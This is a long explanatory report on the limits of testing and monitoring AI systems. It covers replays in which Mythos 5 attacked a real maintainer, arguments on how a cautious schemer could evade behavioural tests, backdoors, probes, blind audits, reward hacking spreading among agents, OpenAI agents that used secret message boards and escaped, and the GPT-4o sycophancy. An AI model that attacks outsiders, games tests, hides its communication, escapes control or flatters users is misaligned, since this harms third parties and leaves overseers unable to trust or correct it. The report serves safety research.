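
### What the replays found

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (October 2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues returned to the worst transcript. When an agent's history gets too long, software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to sixteen statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with another program imitating the internet, or asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

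With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that attacking would be harmful and outside its task. With all sixteen, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs (95 percent interval: 2.5 to 31 percent).

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm a real person. A tester who only asked questions would have missed this large inconsistency between words and actions. The result depends partly on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear inconsistency in just three models.

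Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12 percent, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers recorded favoured simulation, the conclusion that would allow the attack to go ahead. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and the one-sidedness is some evidence for that. However, the maintainer was in fact real, so weak arguments for that conclusion may have been harder to recognise as invalid.

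To see whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent stuck on a cybersecurity task could attack an outsider. They ran each scenario two to five times per model and counted how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
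| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 about equal, but Mythos 5 came out at 60 percent and Opus 4.8 at 8 percent. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs. Even so, no one had expected a difference this large from the earlier assessment. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

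GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have zero attacks in the table, but the two results mean different things. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, the reasons in its reasoning were mostly practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking was easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. With no attacks in 300 runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit on Opus 5.5's attack rate of 1 percent if all the runs were independent, or 3 percent if each scenario counts once.

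But those limits apply only to scenarios like these, which Anthropic's newer models often identified as possible alignment tests. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs, but it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for. The newer Claude models did both much more often. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89 percent of its runs, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10 percent for the other models.

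These suspicions could bias the results in opposite directions. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better than it would in use, while one that thinks it is in a simulation may behave worse because it believes nobody can get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend taking bad behaviour seriously when a model says it is in a simulation, because models also say this in real use. They cite an OpenAI figure that puts this at 0.76 percent of internal traffic. A model that attacks whenever it believes it is in a simulation would also attack real targets when that belief was wrong.

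Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 percent of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers both the replays and the original runs. The institute's researchers say they can't confidently credit better training for the newer models' conduct, because awareness rose at the same time, and running the 100 scenarios another thousand times would not separate the two. That position is more cautious than XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) suggests when it reports that the company and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness explains the conduct.

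### Could behavioural tests rule out scheming?

Mythos 5 appears to have been pursuing its assigned task by unacceptable means. A scheming model, meaning a badly misaligned one that deliberately tries to get around its developer's safety measures, would be harder to catch. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues that behavioural tests are unlikely to show convincingly that a model isn't scheming in this sense.

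Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model is scheming, and wants a test that blocks 95 percent of schemers but only 10 percent of other models. A model that isn't scheming would be 18 times as likely to pass this test as a schemer, so a pass would lower the chance of scheming from 20 to 1.4 percent. Redwood Research thinks that behavioural testing might achieve a ratio of 2 instead of 18, which would lower the chance only to 11 percent, and doubts that it can achieve a ratio of 10.

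One reason for the doubt is that a schemer could wait for something testers can't reliably fake. For example, it might act only when its context contains a million tokens of convincing company records, including research papers written after its release and results of experiments it ran itself. Testers could try to fabricate such records, but a small mistake might reveal the test.

A schemer that can't recognise tests could also get past them by acting very rarely. Suppose the developer tries 10,000 inputs and the model later handles ten million. If the model tries to cause a disaster on one input in a million, chosen arbitrarily, it has a 99 percent chance of passing the test and will make about ten attempts in use. This strategy doesn't work for a model that will get only a few chances to do serious harm, because it would probably pass them all up.

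Searching harder for failures may not help either, because most models misbehave on strange enough inputs whether or not they are scheming. In Kaur's terms, such a search has poor discrimination. Adversarial training can make scheming even harder to detect by teaching a schemer what testers' inputs look like.

The best reply is that these strategies work only if the model very rarely makes a mistake. If a schemer mistakes one test in a hundred for a real opportunity and acts on it, 500 independent tests have a 99.3 percent chance of exposing it. Judging by Mythos 5's arguments about the date and the instruction file, some very capable models are still poor at telling tests from reality. Redwood Research accepts that early schemers may be careless, and that a test could produce very strong evidence that a model is scheming. It also favours continuing to red-team a system while it is in use,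 when testers can work with real material.

The reply is a good reason to run the tests, but it fails against a sufficiently cautious schemer. A model that waits for overwhelming evidence that an opportunity is real will miss most of its opportunities, but it might mistake only one test in 100,000 for a real one. Then 500 tests would have about a 0.5 percent chance of exposing it, and passing them would be almost no evidence that a model isn't scheming. UK AISI gave a similar warning about a clean result on three Anthropic models in November 2025, noting that a model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

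What a clean result could rule out depends on how well the model can recognise tests and how long it would behave well before changing, and the result measures neither. This argument does not assume that current models scheme.

### Backdoors that no tester can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on finding hidden triggers by testing. It considers a dishonest company that trains a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as "approve the loan" and "refuse it". If secure digital signatures exist, the company can deliver a version with a backdoor, a secret way to change the answer to any input by altering the input slightly. Even with both this version and the honest one to query, an efficient tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers has a negligible chance of finding an input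 on which they differ, and so can't tell them apart. "Efficient" means that the tester's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

The theorem covers black-box access, which is what most outside testers of commercial models have. It makes precise the idea that a trigger can be too rare to find, because it holds even if testers choose inputs as cleverly as they like and adapt to every answer. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a result for testers who can read every number in the network and all of its training data. This result applies only to certain simple types of network and rests on stronger assumptions, including that a problem related to lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard to solve.

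Secure signatures exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle the open P versus NP problem.

Recent breakthroughs have not overturned this assumption. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* describes the October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The refutation means that a standard logic problem is easier than most researchers believed. One-way functions can still exist, because they require only that some problems take more than polynomial time, a much weaker condition than the hypothesis. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. They named no algorithms, but said that the newer US post-quantum standards, which include signature schemes, were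 unaffected. The theorem needs only one secure scheme, so breaking another would not refute it.

The theorem requires someone to plant the backdoor deliberately, so it doesn't imply that ordinary training produces undetectable faults. It also covers only detection. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that, for some kinds of function, a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it. If the bank doesn't trust its supplier, the theorem means that no amount of questioning the model can rule out a backdoor.

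### Reading and altering a model's internal activity

A developer can also look at what happens inside the model. The easiest place to start is the chain of thought, the text that many models write before they answer. The investigation of Mythos 5 relied on it heavily. But this text is also model output, and it may omit or misstate what drives the model's behaviour. In the replays, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in 11 to 57 percent of attacking runs, depending on the model. A false justification in the chain of thought can also mislead monitoring software. In a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged the attack, because the model's reasoning made it sound acceptable.

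Interpretability research examines the numbers that a model computes in producing each token. The truth probes in the role-play experiments are one example. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic used a probe on models with planted triggers like those in *Sleeper Agents*. It built the probe without examples of the trigger, using the difference in a model's internal activity between "yes" and "no" answers to general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Given one input that set off the planted behaviour and one that didn't, the probe told them apart more than 99 percent of the time. But it can detect the planted behaviour only when the trigger appears, so it is more useful for monitoring a system in use than for ruling out such behaviour beforehand. Planted faults may also leave clearer traces than faults that arise by themselves.

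Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add a certain kind of note to its code when it believed it was being tested, but not in ordinary use. They then shifted its activity away from the pattern that represents "this is a test". The model began to write code as it did in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clue that it had learned to treat as proof of a test. They had found the pattern in the model before the extra training, so the method didn't depend on knowing what that training had added.

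Anthropic used a similar method before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Suppressing the model's internal signs that a scenario was artificial made it misbehave more in some tests. This is direct evidence that the model's awareness of being tested had been improving its results. Ordinary sessions could not have provided this evidence, however many were run.

The same experiment could help explain why Opus 5.5 never attacked. Researchers could rerun the 100 scenarios while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. If it still never attacked, its training would be a more likely explanation. If it did attack, they would have to check that they hadn't just damaged the model, for example by testing whether equally large changes in random directions also led to attacks. The result would still leave some doubt, because a model might represent "this is a test" in several ways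 and the researchers might suppress only one. The experiment also requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside testers rarely have. It can't rule out hidden triggers either, because a model can respond to a trigger such as a reference number without representing tests at all.

### Blind audits

Researchers can run a blind audit to find out how much such tools help. The audit is a positive control for the whole investigation, including the auditors' judgment about which tool to use.

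In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and its training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

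The contrast suggests that access helps, but three successes are too few to establish a high success rate. The contrast also does not show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams could search the training data too. Automated auditors did less well on the same model. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent identified the objective in 13 percent of its attempts, or 42 percent when another agent combined the findings of many investigations.

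Other faults have proved harder to find. In December 2025, UK AISI published the results of a blind game that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging. One team prepared a set of models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. Probes showed some promise but weren't dependable. Further training on correct answers brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so improvement alone didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

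*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of fourteen planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and don't admit to it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Some interpretability tools helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompted the model under investigation, using other models to generate varied prompts. Several tools that revealed useful evidence when tried separately barely improved the agent's success rate. Success depended strongly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so a detection rate from one set of models may not apply to a fault that arose in another way.

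Anthropic already runs monitors that translate a model's internal activity into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that this kind of translation is proving tractable, but that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team is turning to safety work that can produce results within eighteen months. It says its tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

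## When the system in use is no longer the system tested

The bank ran its 520 clean sessions on build 4.2 of its assistant. Once build 4.3 goes live, the result still describes how build 4.2 behaved, but customers no longer use that build. Changes to other parts of the deployed system can also make a test result out of date, even if the model stays the same.

### What can change after a test

| Part that changes | Example | Results in doubt |
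|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers that training sets) | The bank moves to build 4.3. | All of them |
| System prompt | Someone adds a fee rule that conflicts with an old one. | All of them, starting with contradictions about fees |
| Filters | A new filter blocks questions about fraud. | Results for the whole system, but not for the bare model |
| Tools | The assistant can now close accounts. | Agreement between words and actions |
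| Memory | The assistant starts to remember earlier sessions. | Any result that treats sessions as separate trials |
| Serving software | The provider moves to different chips. | The same answer on repetition, and failure rates, usually slightly |
| Surrounding agents | A second AI agent starts to share its work with the assistant. | Any result from testing the assistant alone |

A narrow update to a model's weights can affect its behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) trained Llama 3 8B briefly on computer code, then asked it to continue paragraphs from Wikipedia. More often than not, a statistical test distinguished its continuations from the original model's. The difference may not matter to anyone, but the bank can't assume that an update meant to improve the assistant's Polish leaves its answers about fees unchanged.

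Tests can also miss the effects of memory. Testers who open a new account for every session never see how the assistant behaves with a customer who has a year of history. What it tells her today may contradict what it told her last month.

Some changes reach users by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists examples from 2025. Three times, a rogue employee or a bad update changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok for users on the social network X. Faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure also made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected the problem. At their peak, these faults affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

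### The same input, different outputs

A tester might try to get repeatable answers by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most likely token. The same prompt can still get different answers, because computers round after every addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example of how the order of addition can change the result in a common 16-bit number format. The next number after 1 in this format is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 then gives 1.0078. But if the computer adds 1 and 0.0016 first, it rounds the result to 1, and after adding 0.0027 it rounds to 1 again.

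Differences this small matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one run, "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 percent, while in another, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent, and the two answers diverged from that word on. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (how many requests the server handles together). One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across these combinations, but didn't vary when the model ran with 32-bit numbers.

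Users can't control the batch size, because it depends on how many other people are using the service. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a chip may do exactly the same calculation whenever it gets the same batch, yet the answer to one request can still depend on which other requests share its batch. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, consider this varying load the main reason nearly all such services give different answers to the same request.

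Engineers can remove much of this variation. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fixed the order of additions in the layers that do most of the computation, and those layers then gave identical results on three generations of chips. They also found a simpler cause of variation. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 includes the current date, so test runs on either side of midnight had different inputs. This alone changed the outputs for as many as 37.6 percent of prompts.

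A measured failure rate is still valid despite serving randomness if testers and customers meet the same mix of server conditions. A bank that tests its assistant only at night, when batches are small, hasn't sampled the conditions of a busy Monday morning. Because of this randomness, asking each of forty set questions once at temperature zero doesn't prove what the assistant will always answer. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), 7.8 percent of prompts sometimes got a refusal and sometimes an answer at temperature zero, and 19.4 percent did at temperature 1.

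### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and four days later it began to withdraw it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change rewarded the model in training for the kinds of answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

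Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated evaluations and had experts on its staff talk to the model. It also gave the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test and compared their reactions with those of other users. The evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like the new version, but some of the experts said the model felt slightly off. None of the evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

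The A/B test was badly suited to catching sycophancy. It relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for earning them. Flattery tends to earn good ratings, so the model's good ratings were no evidence that it wasn't sycophantic. The experts' impressions didn't have this weakness, although nobody could quantify them.

OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In less than a week, "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" had therefore referred to three different systems: the old version, the update, and the update with a new system prompt. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and let such problems block a release.

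### One agent and many

An unchanged agent may also behave differently because of the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them built on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent got a programming problem and a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example with code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

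Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Other agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Agents in these live teams were not randomly assigned to see a cheat, so some of the gap may arise because certain problems lead to more cheating whether or not an agent has seen a cheat. Vaid therefore ran further experiments with planted records, in which 96 percent of agents cheated when the record contained an accepted cheat, compared with 44 percent when it did not. The 44 percent is probably so high because one sentence in the team instructions said that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated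 after reading this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and had not read it.

Rejecting the cheats helped only partly, because the rejected code still gave other agents a working method. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the code cheated too. Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, without any labels. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds, but only to 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

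The tendency to copy an accepted cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see such a cheat, though 84 runs on a small set of problems can't rule out occasional copying.

A developer who had tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have reported a cheating rate of 7 percent, which is accurate for lone agents but about a thirteenth of the rate in teams that had already accepted a cheat. One failure can also set off others, so a team of sixteen agents doesn't provide sixteen independent trials. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of other agents. The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them the first cheat was planted, so they don't show how often a chain of cheating starts in ordinary use.

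### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

Groups of agents have also misbehaved when no experimenter planted a cheat. In spring 2026, OpenAI gave a group of models questions that tested their cybersecurity skills. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the models instead set up a secret message board and swapped ideas for cheating. They used it throughout May and June, and broke out onto the internet. Staff noticed the escape and cleaned up the system, but two days later the agents escaped again, unnoticed. OpenAI shut them down only after they hacked into another AI company in July.

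That company was Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised to isolate its models more strictly and monitor their reasoning more.

In a second case, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki about coding and used it as a message board. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports more than 15,000 edits, going back to mid-May. Outside researchers made the incident public. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI had known for weeks. The company said the case resembled others it had already shared, and that it was past time to set standards for reporting such incidents.

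The misconduct in the message-board case happened during a test, so the case doesn't show that a model passed its tests and then failed with customers. The test was meant to measure how well the models answered questions, and for weeks nobody noticed what else they were doing. Such a test can't support a claim about the models' conduct unless someone also checks that conduct, and if the models cheat, even their skill scores are unreliable.

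*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases in which agents exceeded their instructions or hid what they were doing, gives a more hopeful view. In 25 of its cases, agents did both, but none of them effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. The catalogue therefore concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, it can include only incidents that somebody discovered, so it would probably be missing any case in which an agent successfully erased its traces.

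### Is it still the same model?

If the bank rents its model from a provider, it may see only the text that comes back. It can still check whether the model has changed, by comparing two samples of answers to the same prompts, one from a reference version and one from the service. Gao and colleagues measure the distance between the samples as

(average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

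Suppose the reference model answers a question with "blue" half the time and "green" half the time, and similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 for different ones. Two of its answers match half the time. If the service uses the same model, the expected distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If the service always answers "blue", the distance is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Chance alone produces some distance between two sets of answers, so the auditor mixes all the answers together, splits them into two random groups and recalculates the distance, many times over. If the original distance is larger than 95 percent of the recalculated ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, their test had a median 77 percent chance of detecting changes such as compressed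 weights. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models.

Later methods are cheap enough to run continuously. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of each answer. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. No provider confirmed any of them, and the method can't show whether the model changed or the chips running it did. It also works only for services that reveal these probabilities. On one large marketplace, 23 percent of the services the researchers could reach did so.

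The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the model's output text. They search for prompts whose answers vary even at temperature zero, which happens when two tokens are almost tied and randomness in serving the model affects which one is chosen. A tiny change in the weights usually breaks the tie, and the variation stops. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 services, they found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed that one occurred because the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

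Substitution is harder to detect when a provider secretly sends only a tenth of requests to a cheaper model. Honest providers differ in temperature, default prompts and other settings, so a test has to tolerate those differences. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model, corrects for shifts that affect all the answers alike, and counts the outliers that remain. With 200 requests, it detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, and it wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9 percent of the time. In one set-up, where the substitute was an older release of the same model, it detected nothing. The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model, so outsiders can't use the method on GPT or Claude.

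Even a perfect match on such prompts wouldn't show that the whole system is unchanged. For example, sending the letter "x" would never reveal a new filter for questions about fraud. A mismatch gives the bank a reason to repeat its tests, but it doesn't show whether the assistant has become more or less consistent.

### Looking at the results every day

The bank can also keep testing the assistant while customers use it. These conversations are real, so a model that behaves better when it detects a test has none to detect, although it might still respond as if it were being monitored.

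Suppose the bank accepts a failure rate of up to 1 percent. Each day, it draws 100 conversations at random and has readers count the failures. It could raise an alarm whenever that day's ordinary 95 percent confidence interval lies entirely above 1 percent, which takes four or more failures. If the true rate is exactly 1 percent, this happens on only 1.8 percent of days. But the chance of at least one false alarm is 43 percent over thirty days (1 − 0.9816^30) and almost 100 percent over a year.

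Pooling all the data so far and recalculating the interval every day reduces the problem but does not remove it. An ordinary interval has a 95 percent chance of being right at one moment chosen in advance, and each further look gives an unlucky run another chance to push it over the limit. The statistician Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated in 1969 that, for normally distributed data, a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate on one look has a 14 percent rate after five looks and a 25 percent rate after twenty.

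Repeated checks can produce many false alarms, even when the error rate per check is low. Chauvin and colleagues checked services hourly for a combined 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hours. A 5 percent false alarm rate per check would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms. They reported a change only when the difference was at least twelve standard deviations above its recent average, which is a sensible rule of thumb but has no stated error rate.

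A sequential test keeps the error rate under control however often the bank looks. Its running score is a likelihood ratio, as in the earlier test for dangerous capabilities, and here it compares a failure rate of 2 percent with one of 1 percent. The score starts at 1. Each failure doubles it, and each conversation without one multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. If the true rate is 1 percent, the next conversation leaves the score unchanged on average:

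0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

The bank raises the alarm if the score ever reaches 20, which has at most a 5 percent chance of happening if the failure rate never exceeds 1 percent. To see why, imagine many banks that each stop counting when their score reaches 20. No conversation raises the average score, so the average can't rise above 1. If more than one bank in twenty reached 20, those banks alone would bring the average above 1. The mathematician Jean Ville published the general result in 1939.

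The table shows an invented week in which build 4.3 goes live on Thursday morning.

| Day | Failures in 100 conversations | Total failures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 3 | 1.08 |
| Wednesday | 1 | 4 | 0.79 |
| Thursday | 3 | 7 | 2.37 |
| Friday | 2 | 9 | 3.50 |
| Saturday | 4 | 13 | 21.15 |

The bank raises the alarm on Saturday, after 13 failures in 600 conversations. A single test planned in advance for that day would have needed only 11. The bank needs two more because it can check the results at any time. In return, it doesn't have to assume that the failure rate is constant or that conversations are independent. The argument requires only that each conversation has at most a 1 percent chance of failure, given everything that came before. The bank can therefore keep the same score running through any number of updates.

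A long good period makes this test slow to react, because the score shrinks almost to zero and later failures take a long time to bring it back up. CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, solves this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1. With resetting, the bank will eventually get false alarms even if nothing is wrong, so it has to choose a threshold that makes them acceptably rare.

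### Failures that monitoring finds late or never

By Saturday evening, build 4.3 had been in use for three days. With a million conversations a day and a failure rate of 2 percent, about 60,000 conversations would have gone wrong. The bank can refund a misquoted £3 fee, but some failures can't be undone, and for those a later alarm is little help. The bank would do better to give a new build to 1 percent of customers first. How soon the alarm comes depends on how many conversations the readers check, not how many customers hold, so it would come just as soon, but after about 600 failures instead of 60,000.

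Monitoring also misses any failure that the readers don't recognise. Readers who check one conversation at a time can't see a mismatch between two customers' fees, so the bank should also regularly send the system the same question. If the readers overlook a fault, the score will stay low however long the bank keeps counting. Adding known failures to the daily sample would show how much the readers overlook, but, like any positive control, only for the kinds of fault that were added.

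## What proofs and certified bounds add

Testing and monitoring can miss a failure because nobody tried the input that causes it. A proof can cover inputs that nobody will try, as Chow's three calls did for every sequence of buttons on the telephone menu. Researchers have several ways to prove things about AI systems, or to get bounds with a stated error probability. Each method leaves some questions unanswered, and those questions often matter more to the bank than the proof does.

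### Proving a property for a whole range of inputs

Suppose the bank uses a tiny neural network to score transfers for fraud, and blocks any transfer that scores above 5. The network's only input, x, is the size of the transfer in thousands of pounds. Its one hidden layer has two units, A and B:

A = max(0, 2x)

B = max(0, x − 1)

score = A − B

The bank wants to be sure that it will never block a transfer of between £1,000 and £2,000 by mistake. Instead of trying sizes one by one, it can carry the whole range through the network:

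1. If x is between 1 and 2, then A is between 2 and 4.
2. B is between 0 and 1.
3. The score can't be lower than the lowest A minus the highest B, which is 2 − 1 = 1. It can't be higher than the highest A minus the lowest B, which is 4 − 0 = 4.

No transfer in the range can score above 4, so the bank will never block one. This method, called interval bound propagation, proves this for every transfer size in the range.

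The bound is looser than it needs to be. For these transfers the score is x + 1, which lies between 2 and 3. The calculation combined the lowest A, which requires a transfer of £1,000, with the highest B, which requires one of £2,000. In a deeper network these errors build on each other. The table shows what happens if the score passes through further layers identical to the first.

| Hidden layers | True range of the score | Interval bound |
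|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| 2 | 3 to 4 | −1 to 8 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | −7 to 16 |

With two layers, the bank would still never block one of these transfers, but a bound of 8 doesn't prove it. So a failed proof of this kind is not evidence of a fault.

One remedy is to split the range. If the bank cuts it into four equal pieces and runs each through the two-layer network separately, no piece gets a bound above 5, and the proof works again. But with thirty inputs, each cut into four, there would be about 10^18 pieces. Another remedy is to keep track of how the units depend on the input. In this range A is exactly 2x and B is exactly x − 1, so a program that keeps the formulas finds the true score at once. Where no exact formula exists, the program can bound a unit's value with straight lines above and below it. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021),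 over-approximation can lead such methods to "stupid mistakes", but they work well in practice. For transformers, the type of network behind language models, Huang, Wei and colleagues found tighter lines in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (2026), and the advantage over earlier methods grew with the depth of the network.

### What current tools can handle

The best recent evidence comes from an annual contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The contest tested thirteen tools on proving or refuting properties of networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting problems into smaller cases. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with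 a counterexample.

The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and the winner proved all 18 of the properties set for it, though some allowed changes to only one pixel. Much smaller transformers were harder to verify. For two image transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, the winner proved that tiny changes to the pixels would not alter the answer in 123 of 200 cases. The organisers of that benchmark had removed the easiest cases, so the share for ordinary images would be higher. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but it made ten errors elsewhere in the contest, and a false proof could easily go unnoticed here because the benchmark had also excluded most images with a known counterexample.

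Llama 3.3 70B, the open model in the role-play experiments, has about 900,000 times as many parameters as the larger of those transformers. Memory is one obstacle to verifying a model that large. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that the standard programs need all of a network's weights and bounds to fit on one chip, and it adapts techniques from model training to spread the work over several. But more chips won't stop the bounds from loosening with depth.

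A benchmark called safeNLP comes closest to the bank's problem, because it concerns rewording. It is built from sentences, such as a user's question about whether they are talking to a robot, and generated variations with the same meaning. A language model turned each variation into a list of 30 numbers. The task was to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer for every point in the smallest box that contains all the variations of a sentence. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

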